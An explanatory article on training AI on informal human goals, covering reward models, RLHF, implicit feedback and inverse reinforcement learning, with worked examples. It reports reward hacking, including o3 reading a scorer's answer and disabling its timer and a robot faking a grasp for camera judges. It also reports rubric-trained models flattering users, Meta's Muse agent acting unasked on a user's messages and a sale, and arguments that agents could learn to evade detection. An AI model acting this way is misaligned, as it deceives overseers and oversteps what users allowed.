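# Training AI on informal human goals learned from everyday behaviour

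## What does it mean to train an AI on informal goals?

An informal goal is something a person wants but states only loosely or shows only through behaviour, and it has no exact test of success. "Make this email friendlier" is one example. Another is the wish that an assistant stop ending every answer with a question. Few people would think to say this, but a user shows it by deleting the question before copying the rest. Much of what people want from AI systems is informal in this way. Training on informal goals means turning loose requests, corrections and habits into a signal that changes how a system behaves. The work draws on reinforcement learning, older research into robots that learn by watching people, and, more recently, logs of conversations between people and chatbots.

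### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes it as learning to achieve a goal by adapting behaviour based on experience with an environment. A policy is the rule a person or an AI system uses to choose actions in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make that number as large as possible.

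Suppose a language app sends its user one reminder a day, at eight in the morning or six in the evening. Its reward function gives 1 if the user opens a lesson within the hour and 0 otherwise. At first, the policy chooses each time with equal probability. After forty days, the app has sent twenty reminders at each time, and the user has opened a lesson after four of the morning ones and eleven of the evening ones. The average reward is therefore 0.2 for mornings and 0.55 for evenings. The algorithm shifts the policy towards evenings, though it may still try a morning occasionally in case the user's habits change. The person who wrote the reward function hoped that users who opened more lessons would also learn more, but the procedure never measures whether the user speaks the language better.

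A programmer can write that rule in one line, but nobody can do the same for a friendly email or a clear explanation, so researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to supply the number by predicting how much people would like an output. DeepMind (2017) developed an early version with OpenAI, in which a person watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. The reward model learned to predict those picks, and the agent then trained on the predictions. DeepMind presented the method as a way for people with no technical experience to teach a complex goal that nobody had specified in advance.

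Chatbot developers adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe its standard two-stage form in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. Developers first fit a reward model to people's judgements. They then adjust the language model, which is the policy, so that its answers score as high as possible on average, often with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

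The resulting score predicts whether people will approve, and people can approve of behaviour that fails at the task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, an account of the same early work, describes a robot meant to grasp objects. It learned instead to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that the people judging the video thought they saw a grasp. The researchers dealt with that case by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

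### How a goal reaches a machine

A person can give a machine a goal by writing an exact test for it, describing it loosely in words, or showing it in their behaviour.

An exact test is a formal specification, meaning an objective written precisely enough for a program to score any outcome. Examples include formulas and unit tests, the small programs that check whether other code gives the right output. Mathematics is the clearest example, because a proof checker can accept or reject a formal proof without relying on anyone's opinion. AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, started from around a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs. According to Silver and Sutton, it then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

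Goals stated in words can cover more than tests can, but a person or program has to turn them into a number. Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and outputs a reward based on measurable signals that suit the user's request. For "improve my fitness" it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and for "help me learn Spanish" it might use the user's exam results. The user would also occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust its choice of signals in response. The hard part is choosing the signals, since someone who wants to talk to a Spanish mother-in-law may not care about exams.

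An AI can learn a goal from people's behaviour when the goal is too detailed to state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses driving as its example. To write a reward function for good driving, an engineer would have to list every behaviour that matters, from stopping at red lights to staying off the pavement, and give each a numerical weight, including how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign. Human drivers make these trade-offs every day without stating them. Inverse reinforcement learning uses records of their driving to infer the reward function that would explain it.

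Products combine these routes. Dots, for example, are personal assistants that OpenAI launched in September 2026. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) reports that users give a dot a goal and set limits on what it may do alone. Users give these instructions in words. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that dots "learn what matters to you" and look for ways to help before the user asks, which requires evidence beyond the request. When a dot builds software, tests can check the code.

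### Explicit and implicit feedback

Feedback is explicit when a person gives a judgement on purpose, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. It is implicit when something the person does for another reason is evidence of their judgement. Examples include copying an answer into a document, asking the same question again in other words and abandoning a conversation halfway.

Explicit feedback interrupts the user and costs money to collect, whereas clicks and copies pile up in logs as people work. The price is ambiguity. Wang and colleagues treat a copy as the product of two yes-or-no quantities: whether the user liked the answer, and whether this was an occasion on which the user would act on such a liking. In their notation,

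Y = Y* × T

where Y is 1 if the user copied the answer, Y* is 1 if the user liked it, and T is 1 if the user was disposed to act. A copy therefore shows that the user liked the answer. A missing copy shows much less, since the user may have disliked it, or may have read it with satisfaction and moved on. The disposition to act also varies with the kind of conversation. People copy good factual answers into their notes but seldom copy a line of open-ended chat, however much they enjoyed it. A developer who counted every uncopied answer as a failure would be training the model against good conversation.

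Researchers draw the line between explicit and implicit feedback differently. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classes corrections and clarifications as explicit signals, and disengagement or frustration as implicit ones. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses "implicit" for the feedback it extracts from ordinary chat logs, even where a user plainly wanted something clarified. It helps to ask what the person was trying to do. Someone who types "shorter, please" wants a shorter text and judges the first version only as a by-product. On that reading, most corrections are implicit feedback.

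They are also common. Jin and colleagues had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of the messages, the user tried again and added feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. Just over 1% expressed praise or satisfaction.

### The Spanish learner

Suppose a person tells an assistant, "I want to learn Spanish," and the assistant can see how they spend a free hour each evening. They watch videos on the first two evenings and study Spanish on the third. What should the assistant conclude?

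Several explanations fit this behaviour, and each calls for different help. The learner may want Spanish badly but come home tired and regret the videos by bedtime, in which case it would help to have a lesson ready before the videos start. One evening in three may be exactly as much Spanish as the learner wants, with the videos a well-earned rest, and then the AI should not interfere. The announcement may have been a passing enthusiasm that ended with the third evening, in which case the AI should quietly drop the subject. Or the learner may open the video app simply because it is the first thing on the screen. The first two evenings would then reflect the phone's layout more than the learner's wishes, and rearranging the home screen would help.

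An assistant cannot rely on behaviour or stated wishes alone, because people do things they would rather not do and say things they do not mean. An assistant that counts evenings will conclude that the learner prefers videos by two to one. An assistant that treats what the learner said as final will push Spanish every night, including nights when the learner has good reason to rest. Long-term goals make the record even harder to interpret because, as Silver and Sutton note, a step towards a distant goal may bring no immediate benefit and may even leave the person worse off at first. An hour of verb tables is dull tonight and will help only next summer, if at all, while a video is enjoyable immediately.

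To choose between the stories, the assistant needs a model of the person, meaning an assumption that links what someone wants to what they do, including their errors and habits. Two evenings of videos are strong evidence against the goal of learning Spanish if people always do what they most want, but weak evidence if tired people often don't. Once the assumption is expressed in numbers, we can calculate how much three evenings should change the assistant's opinion.

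### Training, user modelling and imitation

OpenAI's phrase about learning what matters to a user could describe quite different processes. Data from the three evenings might change the AI model itself, go into a file about the learner, or serve as a pattern to copy.

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it responds. Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available Meta model, using conversations in which a user had come back with a complaint or a request for more. They had the model rewrite its earlier answer in light of that message, then trained it to favour the rewrite over the original. The new weights affect everyone who uses the model afterwards. One learner's three evenings would have a very small effect on them compared with the combined effect of a great many other conversations.

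A user model is a stored description of one person's habits, preferences and goals. The assistant consults and updates this description over time, but its own weights don't change. For the Spanish learner, the description might read: "wants to learn Spanish; tends to watch videos in the evening; studied on Wednesday." Jin and colleagues call their version a persona. A language model writes it by summarising a user's past conversations, and it might record that the user likes answers with numbers and statistics.

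The case for such descriptions is that people differ. Jin and colleagues inferred from the conversations of a sample of 5,000 WildChat users that about half preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones, while the rest showed no clear preference. A model trained only to suit the largest group would be too wordy for more than a third of these users. A user model is also easier to correct. Someone can delete the line about videos if it is wrong, whereas a trained network has no such line to delete.

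Imitation means learning to do what people do. A system that imitated the Spanish learner would put on videos two evenings out of three, copying the tired evenings as faithfully as the diligent one. Imitation is sometimes good enough. Language models acquire most of their general competence by imitating human text, and Silver and Sutton grant that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they warn that an agent trained to copy human reasoning may inherit its mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning can use the same records to infer the person's goal, and a system that has worked out the goal may find a better way to reach it than the person did.

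These processes can overlap. Imitation is usually a way of training weights and differs from other training in its target. Jin and colleagues combined training with user modelling. They included each user's persona in the model's training input and gave the model an updated persona when it answered. In their comparison, reinforcement learning on pairs of better and worse answers did better than plain imitation, in which the model was fine-tuned to copy the better answers.

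### Why the matter is practical now

Records of behaviour are plentiful, and assistants increasingly act on what they infer from them. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and 1.2 billion a week by the end of September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that Dots can now sign in to websites on a user's behalf and that some subscribers can complete purchases inside ChatGPT once they approve them. Muse, a rival agent from Meta, passed 10 million downloads within about two months of its launch. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) cites internal company posts saying that Muse had gone into encrypted personal messages unasked and had sent users chats apparently meant for other people. The misdirected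 chats look more like an ordinary software fault than a misread goal. A case in Sataua (2026), *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, is closer to a misread goal. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, put Muse in charge of selling a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. That goal leaves much unspecified, including whether the agent may close a deal alone or give out an address. Muse did both without telling Robb, and it sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from his account when the buyer turned up outside the house late at night.

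## How does this differ from writing the objective down?

Muse mishandled the keyboard sale on points that Robb had never stated, and the obvious remedy is to write them down. Training on a written objective works extremely well when the objective is exact enough for a program to score. But people can write few objectives that exactly, and a capable system can exploit the mistakes in the ones they write badly.

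### What exact tests do well

An exact test takes little effort to run and gives the same result every time. The best ones are in mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, someone writes a formal statement and its proof, and a checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions and permitted axioms. After OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model had proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down, Scientific American reported that Lean certification "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct.

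The following month OpenAI published a much larger batch of results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems, of the roughly 4,000 OpenAI had given the model. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. A developer with a proof checker can tolerate a low success rate, because a failed attempt uses only computing time and the checker will reject it.

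A checker certifies the formal statement, however, which somebody has to translate from the original question. Leech and colleagues noted a few days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some statements leave little room for a mismatch. One, about where the Riemann zeta function can be zero, takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard mathematical library. Other formal statements cover only part of what the papers contain. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on four-dimensional spheres, along with a Lean proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the proof establishes that at least one counterexample exists. The proof doesn't cover the papers'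 further result that there are infinitely many.

Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, and Lean doesn't measure how clearly a proof is explained. Clear explanation is an informal goal even in mathematics, the subject with the best exact tests. OpenAI promised better citations and clearer exposition in future releases. Later in October, it announced further results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which called the manuscripts "raw research data" and described asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

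Most work has no automatic checker like Lean. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This is early evidence, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models. One plausible cause of such a gap is that agents can practise more on tasks that a program can mark. They can attempt those tasks millions of times, but far fewer attempts are possible if an expert has to read each one.

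### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described the best-known early case in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). Their agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. Players normally hit the targets on the way to the finish, but the agent found a lagoon where three of them kept reappearing and drove in circles to knock them over again and again. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

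Newer systems can attack the scoring program. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer compared the program's output with the right answer and timed the program. In one attempt, o3's code searched the scorer's running processes for the answer the scorer had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. After a hack of this kind, METR asked o3 ten times whether the behaviour had matched the user's intentions, and o3 answered no every time.

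The boat agent had no information about racing apart from its points, so a better description of the aim might have helped. But o3 could already describe the aim correctly, and it took the shortcut anyway. A system therefore needs both an accurate idea of what someone wants and training that rewards acting on it. Learning from users doesn't remove the problem either, as the software company Cursor found with Composer, a coding model it trains partly on users' reactions.

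### What happens to whatever the objective omits

The boat's designers did not include finishing the race in the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when an omission like this does serious damage. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy, which is a measurable substitute for what the person wants. The proxy depends on only some of those attributes. The robot then increases the proxy step by step, within physical limits.

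Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The figures below are illustrative and fit this constraint, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

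| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, so a designer checking progress would be pleased. After the midway point, the system can raise its score only by taking attention away from diversity and well-being. The proxy keeps improving, but users end up worse off than before the system started.

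The loss here is small because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits even one attribute eventually pushes the true value below any given level. The person must want more of every attribute, and all the attributes must draw on the same limited resources. The robot must keep optimising until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Finally, for any level of value, the set of possible states at least that good must be closed and bounded, so that no attribute can grow or fall without limit while the true value stays above that level.

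Two attributes are enough to see why. Let *x* be the measured one and *y* the omitted one, let the true value be *x* + *y*, and let the limit on resources be

e^*x* + e^*y* ≤ 2

*x* and *y* both start at 0. The robot can push *x* towards 0.693 but never reach it. Raising *x* from 0.64 to 0.69 forces *y* down from about −2.3 to about −5.1, and each further increase of the same size lowers *y* by more than the last. The robot has no reason to stop, because *y* does not appear in its objective.

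The result depends on the proxy staying fixed while optimisation goes on indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that the person can end up better off by changing the proxy at regular intervals in response to the current state of the world, even if the robot behaves as unhelpfully as the proxy allows. For example, a designer who checked the content system midway and revised its written objective to reward diversity could keep most of the gains.

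### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell had earlier worked with colleagues on a way for the robot itself to treat its reward as a draft. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that designers write rewards with particular situations in mind. A reward that gives good results in those situations may be misleading elsewhere. The robot should therefore ask which true goals would have led a sensible designer to write this reward, given the situations the designer had in view. The assumption about the designer is

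P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is how well, judged by the true reward, a robot would do in the training situations if it followed the written one. The number β expresses how reliably the designer picks rewards that work there. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

The researchers' main example is a robot crossing a landscape. Its designer wrote a reward that covers grass, dirt paths and the target, but gives lava no penalty because none of the training maps contained it. Suppose the robot starts with equal odds that lava is harmless and that crossing it loses 100 points. The written reward would have worked equally well in training either way, so it provides no evidence about lava and the odds stay equal. On a new map, a route across lava saves 4 points. A robot that took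 its reward literally would cross, while one that reasoned about the designer would go round, because crossing would lose 46 points on average. The researchers used an even more cautious rule, in which the robot compares routes by their worst outcome under any plausible reward.

The same caution would steer the robot away from a harmless flower bed if no training map had included one. This approach also assumes the designer tested the reward properly. If β is set too high for a careless designer, the robot will treat the designer's mistakes as intentional.

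### Goals taught without a written reward

Designers can also leave the reward unwritten. In the 2017 work by DeepMind and OpenAI, the best-known demonstration was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do a backflip. It began by moving at random, and a person's picks between pairs of clips trained its reward model. The system asked next about the pairs where it was most uncertain. The reward model turned rewards into predicted picks with the rule

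P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the total rewards it assigned to the two clips. If A scored one point higher than B, the reward model predicted that the person would pick A about 73% of the time. If the person picked B, training nudged B's score up and A's down.

The person made about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot got about 70 hours of simulated practice. OpenAI researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the flip by hand. Their rule multiplied the speed of the robot's backward spin by a factor that grew with its height, its backward movement and the effort of its joints. The robot trained with this rule did flip, but less elegantly than the one trained on comparisons. People also used comparisons to train an agent to keep level with the other cars in Enduro, a racing game that gives points for overtaking.

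A backflip takes a second or two, and anyone can recognise one. The 2021 BASALT contest set longer tasks in the video game Minecraft and deliberately provided no reward function. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) describes the rules. Entrants had to build agents that could find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen up farm animals in a village, or build a house in the village's own style. They received written descriptions and recordings of people doing the tasks. Human judges then watched pairs of videos and chose the better performance. The winning team, KAIROS, wrote down the parts of the goal that were easy to write and used human data for the rest. Its agent learned from labelled images to recognise features of the landscape and copied human players to get around, while hand-written rules fixed the order of the steps.

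### Rubrics and rulebooks

Developers now often use written criteria that are too loose for a program to check but that another language model can apply. A rubric is a list of such criteria for one request. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might list urging the reader to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to the arm (weight 5), asking about medication (weight 3) and using plain language (weight 1). The second model checks which criteria an answer meets. An answer that meets the first and last scores (5 + 1) / 9, or about 0.67, and this score is the reward in reinforcement learning.

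*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) breaks "a good answer" into written criteria for a judging model to apply. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, its best method scored up to roughly 30% higher, in relative terms, than training with a single overall mark from a judging model. Separate criteria leave less for the judging model to decide, but the trained model can exploit them, and it can still exploit the judging model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang and colleagues found that their models had begun to open answers with compliments to the user and to praise their own work, and the researchers had to add a rubric that penalised both.

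A behaviour document covers far more ground. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public prose description of how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI rebuilt it on five values: a model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models' need for good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Under the approach described in OpenAI's earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each instruction has a level of authority, and when instructions conflict, the model should follow the letter and the spirit of the higher one.

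According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the updated Model Spec has a new subsection on how a model should use conversations and memories as evidence of what people want. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules so that style can adapt to each person's preferences. It kept some limits on what a model may infer. For example, a user may ask for a one-sided argument, but the model should not supply one just because it thinks the user would like one.

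*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces passages in which OpenAI says it wants its models to avoid two opposite mistakes. A model makes the first when it follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval, and the second when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and acts on its own conclusion. If a user asks for help with an angry email they might regret sending, the model can say so, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. Similarly, the Spanish learner from earlier could expect the model to mention the lesson occasionally but not to lock the video app.

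These principles are sensible, but they leave the difficult judgements to whoever applies them, such as how likely regret must be before a model mentions it and how often it may do so. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that several principles would support at once, so they teach little about cases where the principles conflict. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow the Spec and is still testing ways to teach the values in it.

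### Rewards built from measurements

Silver and Sutton propose turning the goal "improve my fitness" into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. This is close to a formal specification, since a program can compute the reward at any moment. They also argue that occasional reports of satisfaction from the user could guide a great deal of independent learning. They apply this idea to the worry that an AI might make paperclips until it has used up the Earth's resources. In their view, people would show concern well before then, and the system would adjust its reward.

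Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that learns in brain-like ways, replied in 2025 that this leaves the main problem unsolved. A reward of this kind depends only on what the sensors and the user register. An agent therefore loses reward for deceiving the user only if it gets caught, so training can teach it to avoid detection. The agent can also gain reward by controlling the measurements. If it receives a reward whenever someone presses a red button, it will probably come to want the button pressed, and a capable agent would take over the button if it could. The same problem applies to satisfaction reports. It also applies to the human concern that Silver and Sutton rely on for correction, because the agent can influence whether people become concerned.

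One reply is that reinforcement learning may give an agent a loose collection of habits, with no deliberate plan to obtain reward. Byrnes answers that an agent with a habit of deceiving people is dangerous whether or not it thinks about its reward. A more important limit is that Byrnes has in mind agents that acquire practically all their behaviour through reinforcement learning, whereas today's language models get most of theirs from imitating human text. He also thinks a solution probably exists, because some very capable people have good values. For a fitness app, the objection means little more than someone shaking a step counter. It becomes serious when an agent can tamper with the instruments that measure it, and METR's experiment with o3 shows that a model can already tamper with a timer.

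### Where the error enters

A written objective may differ from what people want. A system that infers the goal instead uses a model of the person to calculate the reward from what they do, so any mistake in that model becomes a mistake in the reward.

The robot that put its gripper in front of the camera is an example. The method assumed that people would pick the clip in which the robot held the object, but they picked the clip in which it appeared to, so the system learned a bad reward that nobody had written. Thousands more picks from the same camera would only have made the system more confident in that reward. The researchers' visual cues helped because they corrected what the judges could see. The faulty assumption is harder to find with everyday behaviour, and researchers have proved that behaviour alone cannot settle which model of the person is right.

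| | Exact test | Prose guidance | Inferred goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the goal | Whoever writes the test, in advance | The authors of the rubric or rulebook, with a model interpreting it | The person, through choices and habits; the developer supplies the model of the person |
| What people can check | Any outcome, automatically and with the same verdict each time | Whether a reader or judging model thinks the output fits the text | Whether the goal predicts the person's later choices, and whether the person agrees with it when asked |
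| Where error enters | In translating the wish into a test, and in whatever the test omits | In gaps, conflicts between principles and the judge's interpretation | In assumptions about how wants lead to actions |
| How a system exploits it | By circling in a lagoon for points, or taking the answer from the scorer | By flattering the judging model, or keeping to the letter of a rule | By producing what people will pick, such as a grasp that only looks real |

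## How can a goal be inferred from a person's actions?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from a record of someone's actions, a reward function that would explain them. Early methods assumed that people act perfectly. Later ones allow for mistakes and compare several candidate goals against the same evidence.

### What one choice rules out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell defined the problem of inferring a goal from actions in 1998, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates his definition. An observer has measurements of a person's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what that person could sense, and a model of the environment. From these, the observer must find the reward function the person is optimising. The observer needs to know what the person could sense because someone who walks past an empty seat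 may not have seen it.

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 five steps from now counts as 5.9 now. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected later rewards, discounted. An hour spent studying verb tables can therefore have a high value even if it brings no immediate reward.

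Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for the problem. They assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal, so every action the person took must be worth at least as much as any alternative. Suppose a commuter drives to work along the coast, which takes 20 minutes and includes 8 kilometres of sea view. The motorway would take 15 minutes and has no view. Let the reward be *a* points per kilometre of view minus *b* points per minute. If the commuter chose the better route, then

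8*a* − 20*b* ≥ −15*b*

so *a* is at least 0.625*b*. Now suppose roadworks lengthen the coast drive to 30 minutes, and the commuter switches to the motorway. That gives 8*a* − 30*b* ≤ −15*b*, so *a* is at most 1.875*b*. Between them, the two mornings show that a kilometre of sea view is worth somewhere between 0.6 and 1.9 minutes of this person's time. The second morning was informative because the circumstances had changed, which is why Russell's definition asks for variety.

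Setting both *a* and *b* to zero also satisfies the inequalities, because a person who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer any route, so every route is optimal. The Gradient points out that a useful reward function must also separate desired policies clearly from undesired ones. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward under which the observed policy outscored the alternatives by the widest margin, which a computer can find efficiently. After the first morning alone, with *a* and *b* limited to values between 0 and 1, the widest margin comes from *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. These values describe a commuter who loves the sea and does not mind how long the drive takes. Many other values also fit the evidence from that morning, and only the widest-margin rule singles these out.

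### Copying the results without finding the goal

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents a way for a learner to perform as well as an expert without identifying the expert's true reward. Its main example is motorway driving, which people can demonstrate far more easily than they can specify.

The algorithm treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. It measures how much of each feature the expert's driving produces, counting later moments for less. It then starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the expert outscores that policy by the most. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights, and the algorithm adds it to a collection. Next, it looks for weights under which the expert outscores every policy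 in the collection, and it repeats the cycle until no weights give the expert more than a tiny lead. The developer can then pick a policy from the collection by hand, or the program can choose one at random before each drive, with odds that bring its average feature totals close to the expert's.

Matching the totals is enough because the reward depends only on them. Suppose the expert spends 90% of the time in the middle lane and 2% too close to the car in front, while the learner spends 88% and 3%. For any two weights whose sizes add up to at most 1, the learner's average reward per moment is at most 0.02 below the expert's. If the engineers forgot a feature, the learner may do worse, but only in proportion to how much that feature can affect the reward.

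This works well for a car that drives on familiar kinds of road. It is less useful for an assistant suggesting something its user has never tried, because the assistant has to infer why the user made earlier choices. Ramachandran and Amir similarly argue for learning rewards because a system that has learned the reward can compute a new policy when the environment changes.

### Allowing for mistakes

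People make mistakes, and strict inequalities handle them badly. If the commuter absent-mindedly takes the motorway on one clear morning with no roadworks, the only non-zero weights that still fit are those that make the two routes exactly equal. Most later work therefore assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always:

P(action) = exp(β × value of that action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

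The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. If one of two options is worth 1 point more than the other, the person picks it 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3. The rule that predicted people's picks in the backflip experiment is this formula with two clips as the options and β set to 1.

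Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for options that are good enough. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best available on average, many patterns of choice are possible. The formula gives the pattern with the highest entropy, which means that it adds no further assumptions. This makes it a sensible default, but it doesn't show that human errors follow the pattern. Under the formula, people make large mistakes less often than small ones. Somebody who opens the same video app every night out of habit may break that rule, and an observer using the formula will interpret the habit as a preference.

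The observer also has to choose β. A beginner and an expert may want the same thing but differ greatly in how reliably they achieve it, and an observer who uses the expert's β for both will mistake the beginner's errors for different preferences. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) therefore has the robot estimate each person's β and preferences together. It tests this on simulated people guiding a robot through zones with different traffic rules.

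Bayes' rule then compares the candidate goals:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / sum of the same product over all candidate goals

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer assigns to a goal before seeing any actions. Ramachandran and Amir combined Bayes' rule with the Boltzmann formula, so their method returns a probability for every possible reward function. They multiply the probabilities of each action, which is valid only if the person follows the same policy throughout and is not exploring to find out what they like.

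The prior can include knowledge about the task. In a dungeon game, for example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure, so two situations that differ only in the lock probably deserve similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir designed a prior that favours such similarities. They also compared their general method with Ng and Russell's on simulated agents that played somewhat imperfectly, in randomly generated environments of 10 to 1,000 states. Their method recovered the true rewards considerably more accurately. But the agents were programs designed to maximise a reward, so the comparison shows little about how well the method works on human habits.

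### The Spanish learner in numbers

These two formulas are enough to infer a goal from three evenings of behaviour by the person who said they wanted to learn Spanish. The person watched videos on the first two evenings and studied on the third. The two candidate goals, "learn" and "relax", have equal priors, and β is 1. Under "learn", an evening of study is worth 2 and an evening of videos is worth 0. Under "relax", study is worth 0 and videos are worth 1.

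The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of each activity on any one evening. If the goal is "learn":

P(study) = e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.389 / 8.389 = 0.8808

P(video) = e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) = 1 / 8.389 = 0.1192

If the goal is "relax":

P(study) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 1 / 3.718 = 0.2689

P(video) = e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.7311

Multiplying across the three evenings gives the probability of the whole record under each goal:

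Learn: 0.1192 × 0.1192 × 0.8808 = 0.0125

Relax: 0.7311 × 0.7311 × 0.2689 = 0.1437

Bayes' rule then gives

P(learn | record) = (0.5 × 0.0125) / (0.5 × 0.0125 + 0.5 × 0.1437) = 0.08

The assistant should put the chance that the person wants to learn Spanish at about 8%. A higher β would lower that chance. With β at 3, it falls to about one in 7,000, because someone who chooses that reliably would almost never watch videos twice if they wanted to learn Spanish.

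Now change the model of the person and leave the goals alone. Suppose the learner feels delayed rewards at half their strength. The benefit of study comes later, so its value of 2 feels like 1 in the evening, while the pleasure of a video is immediate and keeps its full value. Suppose also that the video app exerts an extra pull of 1 on everybody, whatever their goal, because it is the first thing on the screen. The values that drive the choice become:

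| Goal | Pull of study | Pull of video |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Relax | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Under "learn", the two pulls are equal, so each activity has a probability of 0.5. Under "relax", the probabilities are

P(video) = e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.8808

P(study) = e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) = 0.1192

The probabilities of the record are now

Learn: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1250

Relax: 0.8808 × 0.8808 × 0.1192 = 0.0925

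and with equal priors

P(learn | record) = 0.1250 / (0.1250 + 0.0925) = 0.57

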